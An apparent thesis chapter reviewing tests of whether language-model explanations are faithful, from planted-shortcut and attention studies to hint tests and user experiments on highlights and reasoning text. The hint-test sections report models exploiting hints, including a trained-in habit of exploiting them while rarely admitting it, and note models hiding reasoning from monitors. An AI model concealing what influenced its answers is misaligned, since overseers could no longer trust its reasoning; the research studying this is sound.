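Masking tests run the model on unnatural texts. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2022), Bastings and colleagues avoided this problem by planting a cue for the model to use. Suppose a researcher adds the nonsense word "zorp" to some training reviews and labels them all negative, whatever else they contain. The researcher then trains a classifier and checks on new reviews that "zorp" decides the label. If it does, a faithful explanation method should place "zorp" at or near the top when it ranks the words by importance.

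Bastings and colleagues also planted harder rules, such as one in which the label depends on the order of two words. Some popular versions of highlight methods did badly even on the simplest shortcuts, while a basic gradient method that others had considered too crude did remarkably well on BERT. A method that finds a planted word may still fail on ordinary language, where a prediction may depend on many weak cues at once. Failing the test is more informative, because a method that misses such an obvious cue is a poor choice for finding subtle ones in the same model.

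Attention weights were once the obvious choice for highlights because the model already computes them. In *Attention Is Not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace showed that they could often replace a model's attention weights with very different ones and get nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year, in *Attention Is Not Not Explanation*, that Jain and Wallace had picked the substitute weights separately for each input and so hadn't shown that a trained model would have arrived at them. They also argued that whether attention weights explain a prediction depends on what one means by an explanation.

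Sun's second framework, published in *Computational Linguistics* in 2026, tests attention and other highlights on the narrower question of whether a language model took its answer from a supplied passage or from memory. Suppose a model answers from memory that the football club Newport County has its headquarters in Newport. Sun then supplies a passage that places the headquarters in Ankara. If the model now answers "Ankara", the answer came from the passage, and good highlights should point there. In other versions, the passage was irrelevant, or there were two passages and the highlights had to show which one the model had used. The tests covered four datasets and five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

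Sun compared attention, Integrated Gradients and feature ablation, which replaces one word at a time, with a new method called MechLight. A transformer computes attention in many parallel units called heads. For each head, MechLight calculates

contribution to the given answer's score − contribution to the rival answer's score.

It selects the head with the largest difference and highlights the words to which that head gives the most weight.

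One of Sun's measures is how much the scores of the top five highlighted words reduce uncertainty about where the answer came from. With one conflicting passage, feature ablation typically removed about 20% of the uncertainty, MechLight 16.5%, and Integrated Gradients and attention about 9% each. With two passages, MechLight removed about 25% and feature ablation 18%. MechLight was the best method overall, but its highlights still left most of the uncertainty.

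The ranking changed when the task was to find the exact answer word in the passage. Sun scored each highlight list as 1 divided by the answer word's position, so first place scores 1 and third place 0.33. With one conflicting passage, the median score was 0.345 for MechLight, 0.310 for Integrated Gradients and 0.175 for feature ablation. Integrated Gradients could find the answer word fairly well, but it gave little indication of whether the model had used the passage.

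When the highlights missed the answer word, they often marked "The", punctuation, a nearby name or words from the question. All four methods did worse on long passages. With two long passages, feature ablation and Integrated Gradients favoured the later one, while attention and MechLight favoured the earlier one. The pattern held when Sun swapped the passages, so the bias came from position, not content. It is unclear how much of the bias comes from the models and how much from the explanation methods.

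MechLight also has an advantage that it would often lack in practice. It requires the rival answer as input and selects a head according to which of the two answers the model gave. In ordinary use, there may be no obvious rival answer.

Sun ran masking tests on some of the same models and data. With one conflicting passage, attention had the best comprehensiveness score of the four methods for Qwen2.5-7B on both datasets tested. Yet it was among the worst methods for showing whether an answer came from the passage. A high masking score evidently does not mean that a method's highlights can be used to answer a particular question about the model.

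### Explanations that models write about themselves

A language model can also produce its own importance scores and counterfactuals on request. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026), models decided whether two database records described the same thing, scored the importance of each attribute and proposed a change that would reverse their answer. For some models, the attributes with high scores were not necessarily the ones whose change was enough to reverse the answer.

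When the researchers asked how the scores were produced, one model described a simple rule. Attributes that differ between the records get a positive score and those that match get a negative one, with sizes based on general knowledge of which attributes best tell records apart. Anyone could apply that rule by looking at the two records, without knowing how the model reached its answer.

Free-text explanations can fail in a similar way. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) compares the input words that influence a model's answer with those that influence its explanation. A model can do well on tests of whether its outputs are consistent even when different words influence its answer and its explanation.

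### Hint tests of reasoning text

Reasoning text allows a different kind of test. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that cues such as a suggested answer could sway a model without appearing in its written reasoning. Their approach developed into the hint test. A researcher asks the model a multiple-choice question, then repeats it with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the researcher infers that the hint influenced it and checks whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint.

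Chen and colleagues ran the best-known version in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In another experiment, training that rewarded only the final result taught models to exploit hints, but the models acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young extended the test to 12 models whose parameters are public. The models answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints that pointed to wrong options. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The faithfulness rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was only weakly related to model size.

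Young measured the rate in two ways. In one, the model Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a keyword search accepted any reasoning that mentioned the hint in characteristic terms, and three other models judged the rest. The table gives both rates for the five hints that consisted of added text.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keywords, then three judges |
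|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data tags contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The models acknowledged the professor's opinion less often than most other hints when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, but more often than any other hint when measured by keyword search. The two methods set different standards. Reasoning that mentions the professor's opinion and then argues for the same option on other grounds would pass the keyword search, but a judge might decide that the argument did not depend on the professor. Whether such reasoning is faithful is debatable, and the answer has a large effect on the headline figure.

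The wording of the hints matters as well. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues had found. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The result of a hint test therefore depends on the model, the hints and the judge. Whether a hint is harmful or helpful can make an even bigger difference. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

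Many products show users only the final answer or a summary of the reasoning. In a rougher keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young calls this suppression, which goes further than the evidence, since a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Still, a user who sees only the answer would not learn about the hint.

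A hint test covers one influence that the researcher chose in advance, so reasoning that mentions the hint may still misrepresent everything else that led to the answer. A failure to mention the hint is ambiguous too. Sun cites work by Zaman and Srivastava suggesting that a model may leave out a cue because its reasoning was too short, not because the reasoning it wrote was false.

### Whether the tests of reasoning measure the same thing

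Other tests alter the reasoning. A researcher can cut the text short, insert a mistake, paraphrase the opening or replace all of it with filler such as dots. If the answer depends on the reasoning, it should change in every case except the paraphrase. Researchers can also compare the input words that influence the reasoning with those that influence the answer, or train the model to forget the knowledge stated in a step and then check whether the answer changes.

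Sun examined whether these six tests measure the same property. A model wrote several reasoning texts for each question, and Sun used one of the tests to pick out the most and least faithful. Sun then trained the model to favour the more faithful texts and scored it on all the tests. If the tests measured the same property, training for one should improve the results on the others. The experiment used three models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions, one on elementary science and one on logic.

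The results were mixed. Training for one of the four tests that alter the text improved the forgetting score in 40 of 48 combinations of model, test, training method and dataset. Training for the forgetting test improved the other scores in 47 of 55. But training for one kind of alteration often failed to improve the results for another, as with inserted mistakes and paraphrases. The gains could be small. On the science questions, training for the filler test raised the forgetting score by an average of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.05 from training for the forgetting test.

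*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026), the paper on which this chapter of the thesis is based, also examined how the texts had changed. After training for the alteration tests, the reasoning matched the answer better and contained less justification of an answer already chosen. After training for the forgetting test, it stated relevant facts more explicitly. These are different improvements, so a developer who reports a gain on one test has not shown the other improvement.

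The forgetting test carried over best, so it is the more promising target for training, but this does not show that it is the correct measure. Sun notes later work in which making a model forget irrelevant or scrambled text also changed the scores substantially, so some of the effect may come from damage caused by the forgetting procedure.

All these tests also need written reasoning, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

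## Experiments on how lay readers understand highlighted words

A highlight that reflects the model accurately can still mislead a reader who misinterprets it. Darker highlighting means that a word mattered more, which seems hard to misread. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested whether lay readers understand highlights this way.

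### Rating what the colour already shows

The first of their three experiments used 50 people from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Each person read 150 short sentences from reviews, such as "Great Service, Thanks Don." The stronger the red background behind a word, the more the word had supposedly mattered to a model that classifies sentiment. The readers then rated how important one randomly chosen word per sentence was to the model, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important). The colours already showed the answer, so a reader could do the whole task by looking at them and ignoring the words.

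Schuff and colleagues looked for patterns in the ratings rather than marking individual ones as wrong, because no rule converts a shade of red into a number from 1 to 7. If two words have the same shade and people tend to rate the longer one higher, something other than colour is affecting how they read the display.

A computer coloured each word according to a random score between 0 and 1, rather than a real model's output, and drew new scores for each reader. This covered all strengths of colour evenly and avoided tying the results to one attribution method. Random scores also separate colour from meaning. A real sentiment classifier would probably give "superb" a dark shade, and if people then rated "superb" highly, it would be unclear whether they were following the colour or their own view of the word. With random scores, "superb" is pale as often as it is dark. However, many of the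 displays look absurd, and a reader who sees a deep red full stop might reasonably doubt what the display shows.

The readers gave 7,500 ratings. Schuff and colleagues dropped 58 of them, for very long words or very slow answers, and fitted a statistical model called an ordinal generalized additive mixed model to the rest. It treats each rating as the result of a sum:

perceived importance = f₁(colour) + f₂(word length) + f₃(sentence length) + … + adjustments for the reader and the sentence.

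Each f is a curve whose shape comes from the data, so an effect can rise and then fall. The total is a position on a hidden scale, which six cut points divide into the seven possible ratings. In this experiment, a total between 3.29 and 5.15 meant a rating of 4. The adjustments allow for people who give high ratings to everything and for people who follow the colours more closely than others. If the curve for word length is flat, length made no difference once the model had accounted for colour and everything else.

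Colour was by far the strongest influence. Its curve covered a much wider range than any other, and its test statistic, which grows with the evidence that a factor matters, was 729. For every other property of the word, sentence or display it was below 5. So people did broadly understand the highlights. But several things that should have been irrelevant also shifted the ratings:

- Ratings rose with word length up to about eight characters and then fell.
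- The same shade got a lower rating in a longer sentence, and a lower one when other words in the sentence were darker.
- Strongly positive and strongly negative words got higher ratings than fairly neutral ones.
- Ratings crept upwards over the 150 sentences.

### Which distortions came back

In the second experiment, 25 German speakers rated words in 150 German sentences, this time for a model that was supposedly checking facts. The scores were again random. The third experiment returned to English reviews, with 60 new people and scores that Integrated Gradients computed for a real sentiment classifier. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by the same five researchers, used 150 sentences from Wikipedia and a fact-checking task. In the follow-up, 64 people saw random scores and 36 saw SHAP values from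 a real model.

The table shows which factors had a statistically significant effect on the ratings. The third column covers only the ordinary colour display, and the last covers only the random scores.

| Factor | English reviews, random | German facts, random | English reviews, real scores | Wikipedia, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Word length | yes | yes | yes | yes |
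| How many cases the reader had already seen | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no | no |
| Colour rank within the sentence | yes | no | yes | no |
| Capital letters | no | yes | no | yes |
| Grammatical role | no | yes | no | yes |
| Position in the sentence | no | yes | no | no |
| Word frequency | no | no | yes | no |
| Positive or negative sentiment | yes | not tested | no | not tested |

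Word length is the only distortion that appears in every column, and it also appeared with the SHAP values. The other results are mixed, though a "no" is weaker evidence than a "yes". The third experiment split its ratings among three kinds of display, which left about 3,000 for ordinary colours, compared with 7,500 in the first. It was also a poor test of sentiment, because a real sentiment classifier tends to give emotional words high scores, which makes the effect of colour hard to separate from the effect of meaning.

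Capital letters and grammatical role mattered in both fact-checking columns but in neither review column. The difference in task may explain this. In the German experiment, numbers and time expressions such as "today" got especially high ratings. Schuff and colleagues suggest that such words seem more relevant to whether a statement is true than to whether a review is favourable. A German word entirely in capitals gained 1.9 on the hidden scale, or roughly one point in the rating, but that estimate was very uncertain. A capital first letter added 0.4, or about a quarter of a point.

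None of these readers had to accept or reject a label, so their ratings measure only what they understood from the display. Someone might rate a long word half a point too high and still make the same decision about the review, or read every shade correctly and still accept a wrong answer. Only an experiment that includes decisions can show whether the misunderstandings make those decisions worse.

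### The colour of the next word

Readers of "The company has been headquartered in New York" treat "New" and "York" as one unit, but most attribution methods score them separately. Jacovi and colleagues asked whether the colour of "New" changes how important "York" seems.

They extended the statistical model with the difference in colour between each rated word and its left and right neighbours. They also distinguished neighbours that form a phrase with the rated word from those that merely stand next to it. Two words counted as a phrase only if they formed a grammatical unit in the sentence and occurred together unusually often in text.

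When the scores were random, people's ratings of a word shifted towards the colour of the word on its left if both belonged to the same phrase. If "York" was medium red and "New" was darker, people rated "York" as more important than its colour alone would predict. Unrelated neighbours on either side had the opposite effect, so a dark neighbour made the rated word seem less important. Psychologists call the first effect assimilation and the second contrast. A right-hand neighbour in the same phrase had no detectable effect.

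With SHAP values, the right-hand neighbour in a phrase affected ratings. It pulled them towards its own colour when the rated word was pale and pushed them away when the word was medium red. Jacovi and colleagues suspect this is because SHAP values for nearby words depend on one another, while random scores do not. I would hesitate to base a display on the exact pattern, because two of the three significant effects with random scores only just passed the usual 5% threshold.

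In both versions, a word's neighbours affected how readers understood its highlighting, and left and right neighbours had different effects. Jacovi and colleagues call the study a proof of existence for English text and online workers.

### Proposed causes and two repairs

Schuff and colleagues trace the distortions to three sources, one of which is that people project their own reasoning onto the model. When asked what mattered to the model, people partly answer the easier question of what would matter to them, which would explain why they rated emotional words higher. Some readers' comments show this. One person noticed that a full stop was red but gave it a 3 because they could not see why a full stop would be important.

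Visual perception also affects how people read highlighted words. A long word has a larger coloured area, and people judge a shade against the shades around it. One reader said they rated a word 3 because they counted four levels of highlight in the sentence and placed the word third. Some readers treated very pale words as having no colour.

The third source is learning over repeated cases. Schuff and colleagues think people start with cautious ratings, to leave room for more extreme sentences, and adjust as they see more. The German ratings levelled off about halfway through, perhaps because longer sentences showed readers more colours sooner. The English ratings were still rising at the end, so someone who checks a model on ten or twenty cases may never settle into a consistent way of reading the display.

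The third experiment also tested two repairs, bars and corrected colours. Each of the 60 people saw 50 sentences with ordinary colours, 50 with bars and 50 with corrected colours. Every word's bar had the same drawing space, whatever the word's length, and the top and bottom of that space marked the highest and lowest possible scores.

The corrected colours were more elaborate. Schuff and colleagues used the statistical model from the first experiment to predict how important a word would seem in its sentence (p) and how important the same shade would seem in a neutral setting (p_ref). The predicted bias is

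b = p − p_ref.

The procedure makes a word paler if b is positive and darker if b is negative. Changing one word's shade alters how its neighbours rank, so the procedure goes through the sentence repeatedly, in smaller and smaller steps. In one example, it made "thanks" paler and the three dots at the end darker. By the statistical model's own predictions, it removed 95% of the bias in "Great people!"

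Real readers were harder to correct. The table gives the results for the two distortions that the repairs affected most clearly.

| Display | Effect of word length | Drift over repeated cases |
|---|---|---|
| Bars | removed | remained |
| Corrected colours | replaced by a different distortion, about as large | removed |

The success of the bars is also good evidence that the word-length effect is visual. If people had rated long words higher because they thought long words carry more meaning, they should have done the same with bars. It is less certain that the corrected colours worked, because the drift with ordinary colours was not statistically significant in this experiment, so there may have been little to correct. Most other distortions remained with both the bars and the corrected colours. People still judged words relative to one another when they saw bars, although Schuff and colleagues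 had expected the bars' fixed ends to prevent this.

Another drawback of corrected colours is that they no longer show the scores the attribution method produced, so a practitioner who reads shades accurately would infer the wrong scores.

Bars may also be unpopular. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) asked five medical experts to each sort 200 research abstracts by type of study, with attention weights shown in different ways. For systematic reviews, the experts rated the helpfulness of background colour at 2.58 out of 5 and of bars under the words at 1.75. Bars also scored worse for effort (56.5 against 42.4 out of 100) and frustration (49.4 against 30.3). The study had very few participants, none of them lay readers, and their ratings don't measure how accurately they read the displays. Still, a designer who switches to bars to remove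 the word-length effect may produce a display that people would rather not use.

### Words that predict the "wrong" thing

A reader can correctly see that a word mattered without knowing why. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, studied words whose role in a classifier seems counterintuitive. In their Amazon reviews, "problems" predicts a positive review because satisfied customers write "no more problems" or "without any problems". In reviews of car products, "fit" predicts a negative review because people seldom mention fit unless a part doesn't fit. These are real patterns in how people write, and Qu and colleagues chose only words whose removal made the classifier significantly less accurate.

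Each of 300 participants saw four such words, one at a time and outside any sentence. For each word, they judged whether it pointed to a positive or a negative review, listed situations in which someone might use it that way, and decided whether the system should treat it as strong evidence (the right answer was always yes).

Without help, participants did no better than guessing. They got the direction right 50% of the time, and 25% of the time they both got it right and accepted the word as strong evidence. Qu and colleagues had deliberately picked puzzling words, so the results show how little intuition helps when a word's role is not obvious, but they don't measure how people cope with ordinary highlights.

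Five other groups got some form of help. One form was a pie chart of how many positive and negative training reviews contained the word. Another was a set of 50 example reviews, half of them positive. The third was a list of typical phrases, such as "5 minutes to install" and "broke within minutes" for the word "minutes". The table shows where each group did significantly better than the group without help.

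| Help | Direction of the word | Direction and strength as evidence | Valid situations listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pie chart | yes | yes | no |
| Example reviews | no | yes | yes |
| Typical phrases | yes | narrowly missed | yes |
| Pie chart and examples | yes | yes | no |
| Pie chart and phrases | yes | yes | yes |

The pie chart helped people accept the right answer but not explain it. Qu and colleagues worry that such figures could lead people to approve of a model without understanding it. Participants who saw only the pie chart apparently noticed that it did not help them understand the system, since they rated the system no more understandable or trustworthy than the group without help did.

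People rarely had trouble finding something to write, and listed 3,447 situations or reasons across all the groups. Most were sample phrases, but 347 were based on a word's meaning or usual use, such as "heavy means sturdy", and 56 on what reviewers tend to bother mentioning. One participant observed that people aren't usually happy just because something works. A few relied on grammar, such as the argument that "star" is less favourable than "stars" because it is singular.

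An entry in these lists counted as valid if it used the word in a product review and matched the direction the participant had chosen, even if that direction was wrong. Someone who decided that "problems" signals a negative review could write "I had problems with it" and get full credit. A sensible reason is therefore not evidence that the reader has found the classifier's pattern. Qu and colleagues also point out that readers in the experiment by Schuff and colleagues made up reasons for randomly placed highlights.

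Lay readers notice that highlights lack reasons. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) showed 166 people highlights and written explanations for a system that detects fake reviews. On a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (written text much better), the average rating was 1.31 for understandability and 1.22 for trust. Many participants found the highlights arbitrary, and one asked for "a short note next to the highlights" explaining why the words were relevant.

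Five of the questionnaire's six scales were so closely correlated that they may mostly reflect one general preference, so these ratings should not be counted as six separate results in favor of prose. The texts also had an advantage in plausibility, because a language model wrote them using cues that people had named in earlier interviews, such as contradictions and a promotional tone. Naveed and colleagues did not test whether the texts were faithful to the classifier.

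### Conclusions that the explanation does not support

Xuan and colleagues measured more directly how often people draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. They asked 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, to judge two statements about each of four explanations. Each explanation showed whether one statement was true or false but gave no basis for judging the other, so the right answer for that one was "cannot infer".

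One of the explanations was a bar chart of how important each measurement was to a model that predicts disease risk. The chart shows whether glucose is the most important measurement, but not whether a higher insulin level would raise the predicted risk, because the bars represent the size of each measurement's influence and not its direction. Each person judged eight statements, and "cannot infer" was the right answer to four of them, but people chose it fewer than twice on average.

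People judged 68% of the answerable statements correctly with the bar chart, 85% with a map of how the prediction changes with two measurements, 53% with counterfactual explanations, and 50% with the model's own equation or decision tree. They recognized what an explanation left open most often with counterfactuals, but still only 39% of the time, not far above the 33% expected from random guessing among three options.

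People who judged the answerable statements correctly were more confident than those who got them wrong. But on the unanswerable statements about the bar chart, people who drew an unsupported conclusion were more confident than those who did not. The quiz format may explain some of this, since people tend to expect every quiz question to have an answer.

This experiment used medical measurements such as glucose and body mass index instead of text, and its bar chart described the model as a whole, whereas highlights usually describe one prediction. The percentages therefore can't be applied to highlighted words. However, the simple models' explanations were exactly right, unlike those for most text classifiers, so the mistakes came from the readers.

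Readers can easily make the same kind of mistake with text, as when someone sees "not" highlighted and concludes that the program understands negation. A single-colour highlight doesn't even show whether the word counted for or against the label. Xuan and colleagues suggest pairing explanations, such as an importance chart and a counterfactual, so that one supplies what readers would otherwise invent. They did not test whether this works.

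## Experiments on how readers understand a model's written reasoning

Written reasoning seems to supply what highlights lack, because it puts reasons into sentences and arranges them in order. Readers can use it to work out how the model reached its answer and to check whether the written steps support that answer. A text that is good for checking the argument can still be a poor guide to how the model reached its answer.

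Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, show how this can happen with a simple program that calculates Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program writes the numbers one at a time, calculating each from those before it. For example, 42 is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. The list contains every number used in this calculation, but not the calculation itself. Another program could add 10 to each number before writing it down and subtract 10 when reading it back. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and still answer 42. Anyone who knows the formula can check the first program's list without knowing how the program produced it.

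A language model carries nothing from one word to the next except the text so far, so that text has to contain whatever the model needs to continue. It need not record the model's calculations, and a phrase may serve a different purpose for the model than a reader would expect. *State over Tokens* concludes that reasoning text is not a faithful explanation. That is too strong as a general verdict, since models in the hint tests did acknowledge many of the hints.

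### The sentence-deletion test

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can trace the process. Two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, wrote reasoning for 15 easy arithmetic problems and solved them all. The researchers then chose a target sentence in the reasoning, deleted one earlier sentence, kept everything else and had the model write the target again. If the new sentence meant something different, they counted the target as dependent on the deleted sentence. In symbols, sentence t depends on sentence c if

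M(q, all sentences before t) ≉ M(q, the same sentences without c).

Here M is the model's next sentence, q is the problem and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". The test skips the sentence just before the target, because a model that loses its last sentence writes it again. The models always chose the most probable next word, so random variation could not cause a change. A separate language model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences on a 10-point scale. Ratings of 2 or less counted as a change, ratings of 8 or more counted as no change, and the researchers excluded the rest.

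Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree answered the same 50 questions. Each question showed a model's reasoning up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences. The target depended on exactly one of them. As a hint, people saw how the target would begin if that earlier sentence were missing.

In one example, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." If one of four sentences were removed, the model would start with "So first, maybe I should find" instead.

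| Option | Earlier sentence |
|---|---|
| A | An opening remark that James is doing sprints |
| B | A restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres |
| C | "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." |
| D | An announcement that the components come first |

Without B, the model could still get the 60 metres from the problem, though B looks right because it mentions that distance. In this test, the right answer can be a sentence with no facts in it. For a question about a download interrupted by a computer restart, the right answer was "First, let me break down the problem into parts," but most people chose the sentence describing the interruption.

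People chose correctly 29% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. People with a science background did no better than others, nor did those who used AI more often or already knew about reasoning text. Spending longer on a question didn't help either.

At least half the people agreed on an answer for 25 of the 50 questions. The paper's abstract gives the accuracy of these shared answers as 42%, while its introduction and results give 40%. The 40% must be correct, because 10 out of 25 is 40% and 11 out of 25 is 44%. Levy and colleagues call the consensus a shared illusion, but the group evidently did pick up some information, since its most popular answer was right on 20 of all 50 questions (40%) and guessing would get 12 or 13.

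The average also combines very different scores for the models. People scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 20.9% on Qwen's, which is worse than guessing. Something about the Qwen questions must have steered people towards wrong answers. It might have been the model's style or just the particular questions. There were only about 25 questions for each model, and having 80 people answer them doesn't rule out the second explanation.

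### What a changed sentence means

The deletion test measures whether removing a sentence makes a difference, not whether the model used it. In a problem about sheep in three cities, the target is the calculation that Charleston has 4 times 20 sheep. Most people chose an early sentence stating that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. But a later sentence repeats this fact, so deleting the first mention made no difference. Reasoning texts contain a lot of repetition, so people who look for the sentence with the relevant content will often choose wrong. This may partly explain the low score on Qwen's texts, which include the sheep problem.

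Deleting filler can also change the next sentence for trivial reasons. In a problem about buying glasses, the model has already reached the correct total of $64 when it writes the target sentence, "Wait, is that right?" Without the opening words, "Okay, let's see," the model states the total instead of questioning it. The deletion removes a double-check, but there is no sign that it would change the answer. In a problem about vacuum cleaners, the researchers deleted a restatement of the problem, and the model restated it. The test counts both changes as dependence.

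Levy and colleagues did not measure whether the final answer changed. In a separate experiment, *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that a model could still recover the right answer from the remaining steps after an important one was removed. The 29% figure is therefore good evidence that people cannot predict which deletion will change a model's next sentence, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand how the model reached its answer.

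A test that uses only the most probable continuation can also mislead when two continuations are almost equally likely. Removing a filler phrase may then change which one ranks first, and the test will record a complete change. *Thought Anchors* (2025) instead has the model continue the text many times and measures how much a sentence changes the probability of a later sentence or of the final answer. Macar (2025), in *Thought Branches*, also counts how many attempts it takes before the removed content stops coming back. Readers might score better against measures like these.

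*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) does, though, provide some evidence that the mismatch is real, without depending on anyone's guesses about deleted sentences. The paper maps which steps build on which according to the wording of the text. It compares this map with a measure of influence that hides one step and records how much the probabilities of the words in a later step change. For the model QwQ-32B on competition mathematics, the influence scores predicted the links in the text hardly better than picking the nearest earlier steps did.

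### Finding planted errors in six formats

A reader can check that 3 × 3 × 60 is 540 without knowing which earlier sentences the model needed. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) studied this kind of checking in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* They had GPT-5 solve 140 arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, and kept only the 27 that it solved correctly in every format. For nine of these, they also made flawed versions, each with either one wrong calculation or one false premise.

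The 50 participants came from classes that the lead researcher taught. Each looked for errors in one problem shown in all six formats, some of which contained an error. The table gives the number of responses behind each result. "Located" covers only people who named a particular step in a flawed text. A false alarm means someone reported an error in a sound text or couldn't decide.

| Format | Votes for most helpful | Noticed the error | Located it | False alarms |
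|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60%) | 3 of 24 (13%) |
| Simple steps | 11 | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95%) | 2 of 26 (8%) |
| Several attempts and a vote | 0 | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73%) | 13 of 104 (13%) |
| Plan, then solution | 13 | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| Series of smaller questions | 11 | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| General template, then solution | 7 | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52%) | 4 of 23 (17%) |

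The other five people saw no difference between the formats.

Lim and colleagues' data only partly support their conclusion that people prefer structured formats but check simple steps better. The plan format beat simple steps by just two votes. People noticed more than 90% of the errors in every format, so simple steps had no advantage there. The false-alarm rates of 8% and 21% come from only two and five responses, respectively. Even if the two formats were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in four.

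The results for locating errors are stronger. The gap between simple steps and the plan or template format is hard to attribute to chance, although simple steps did about as well as the series of smaller questions. However, all the results come from only nine problems. The formats also did not all contain the same errors, because the researchers planted errors in the factual problems in only two formats. Participants could also compare versions of the same problem, which makes an error easier to spot than in ordinary use.

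Participants who located an error did not always understand it. Of the 109 responses that picked the right step, only 43 also named the right type of error. Participants also disagreed about which step of a sound text mattered most for the answer. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the formats, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

In another part of the experiment, people said they would be more likely to verify a direct answer than one in any of the other formats. Their lower inclination to check the other formats could be a problem, or it could be sensible if the reasoning had already let them do some of the checking. The ratings can't show which, because all the answers in that part were right.

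### Flawed reasoning and a confident tone

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, asked people to check reasoning on questions where the answer is less clear-cut. Each of 800 online workers in the United States saw one picture with a short description of a situation, a chain of reasoning and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The verdict either matched or contradicted the majority opinion, as labelled in an existing dataset.

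The reasoning was either sound or had one of three flaws: an omission of a necessary step, an internal contradiction, or a hallucinated detail that was not in the picture or description. Participants said whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error". They also rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements without human review.

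| Verdict | Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches label | Sound | 4% | 5.86 | 4.45 |
| Matches label | Omission | 31% | 5.15 | 3.72 |
| Matches label | Contradiction | 55% | 4.62 | 3.10 |
| Matches label | Hallucination | 51% | 4.68 | 3.02 |
| Contradicts label | Sound | 27% | 2.54 | 1.97 |
| Contradicts label | Omission | 48% | 2.81 | 1.98 |
| Contradicts label | Contradiction | 82% | 2.45 | 1.55 |
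| Contradicts label | Hallucination | 78% | 2.07 | 1.43 |

Park and colleagues emphasise that people report fewer errors when they agree with the verdict, but this is also true when the reasoning is sound. When the verdict matched the label, a contradiction in the reasoning raised the share of people who reported an error by 51 percentage points, from 4% to 55%. When the verdict did not match the label, a contradiction raised it by 55 points, from 27% to 82%. The increases for hallucinations were 47 and 51 points, and for omissions 27 and 21. People could tell flawed reasoning from sound reasoning about equally well in both cases, and disagreeing with the verdict mostly made them more willing to report an error.

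This may not be a mistake. Someone who thinks a verdict is wrong has reason to suspect the argument for it, and an argument that seems sound may still rest on a moral premise the reader rejects.

Trust and agreement were closely correlated (0.82), but people did not judge by the verdict alone. When the verdict matched the label, average trust fell from 4.45 for sound reasoning to about 3 for reasoning with contradictions or hallucinations.

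Omissions were the hardest flaw to find, which may partly be due to how the question was worded. People don't necessarily think of a missing step as a factual or logical error, especially if they can fill it in themselves. Park and colleagues found a similar effect when they had a language model check the reasoning. It caught 31% of omissions with the general question and 79% with definitions of the three flaws, while its false-alarm rate stayed at 20%. They didn't try the more specific question on people.

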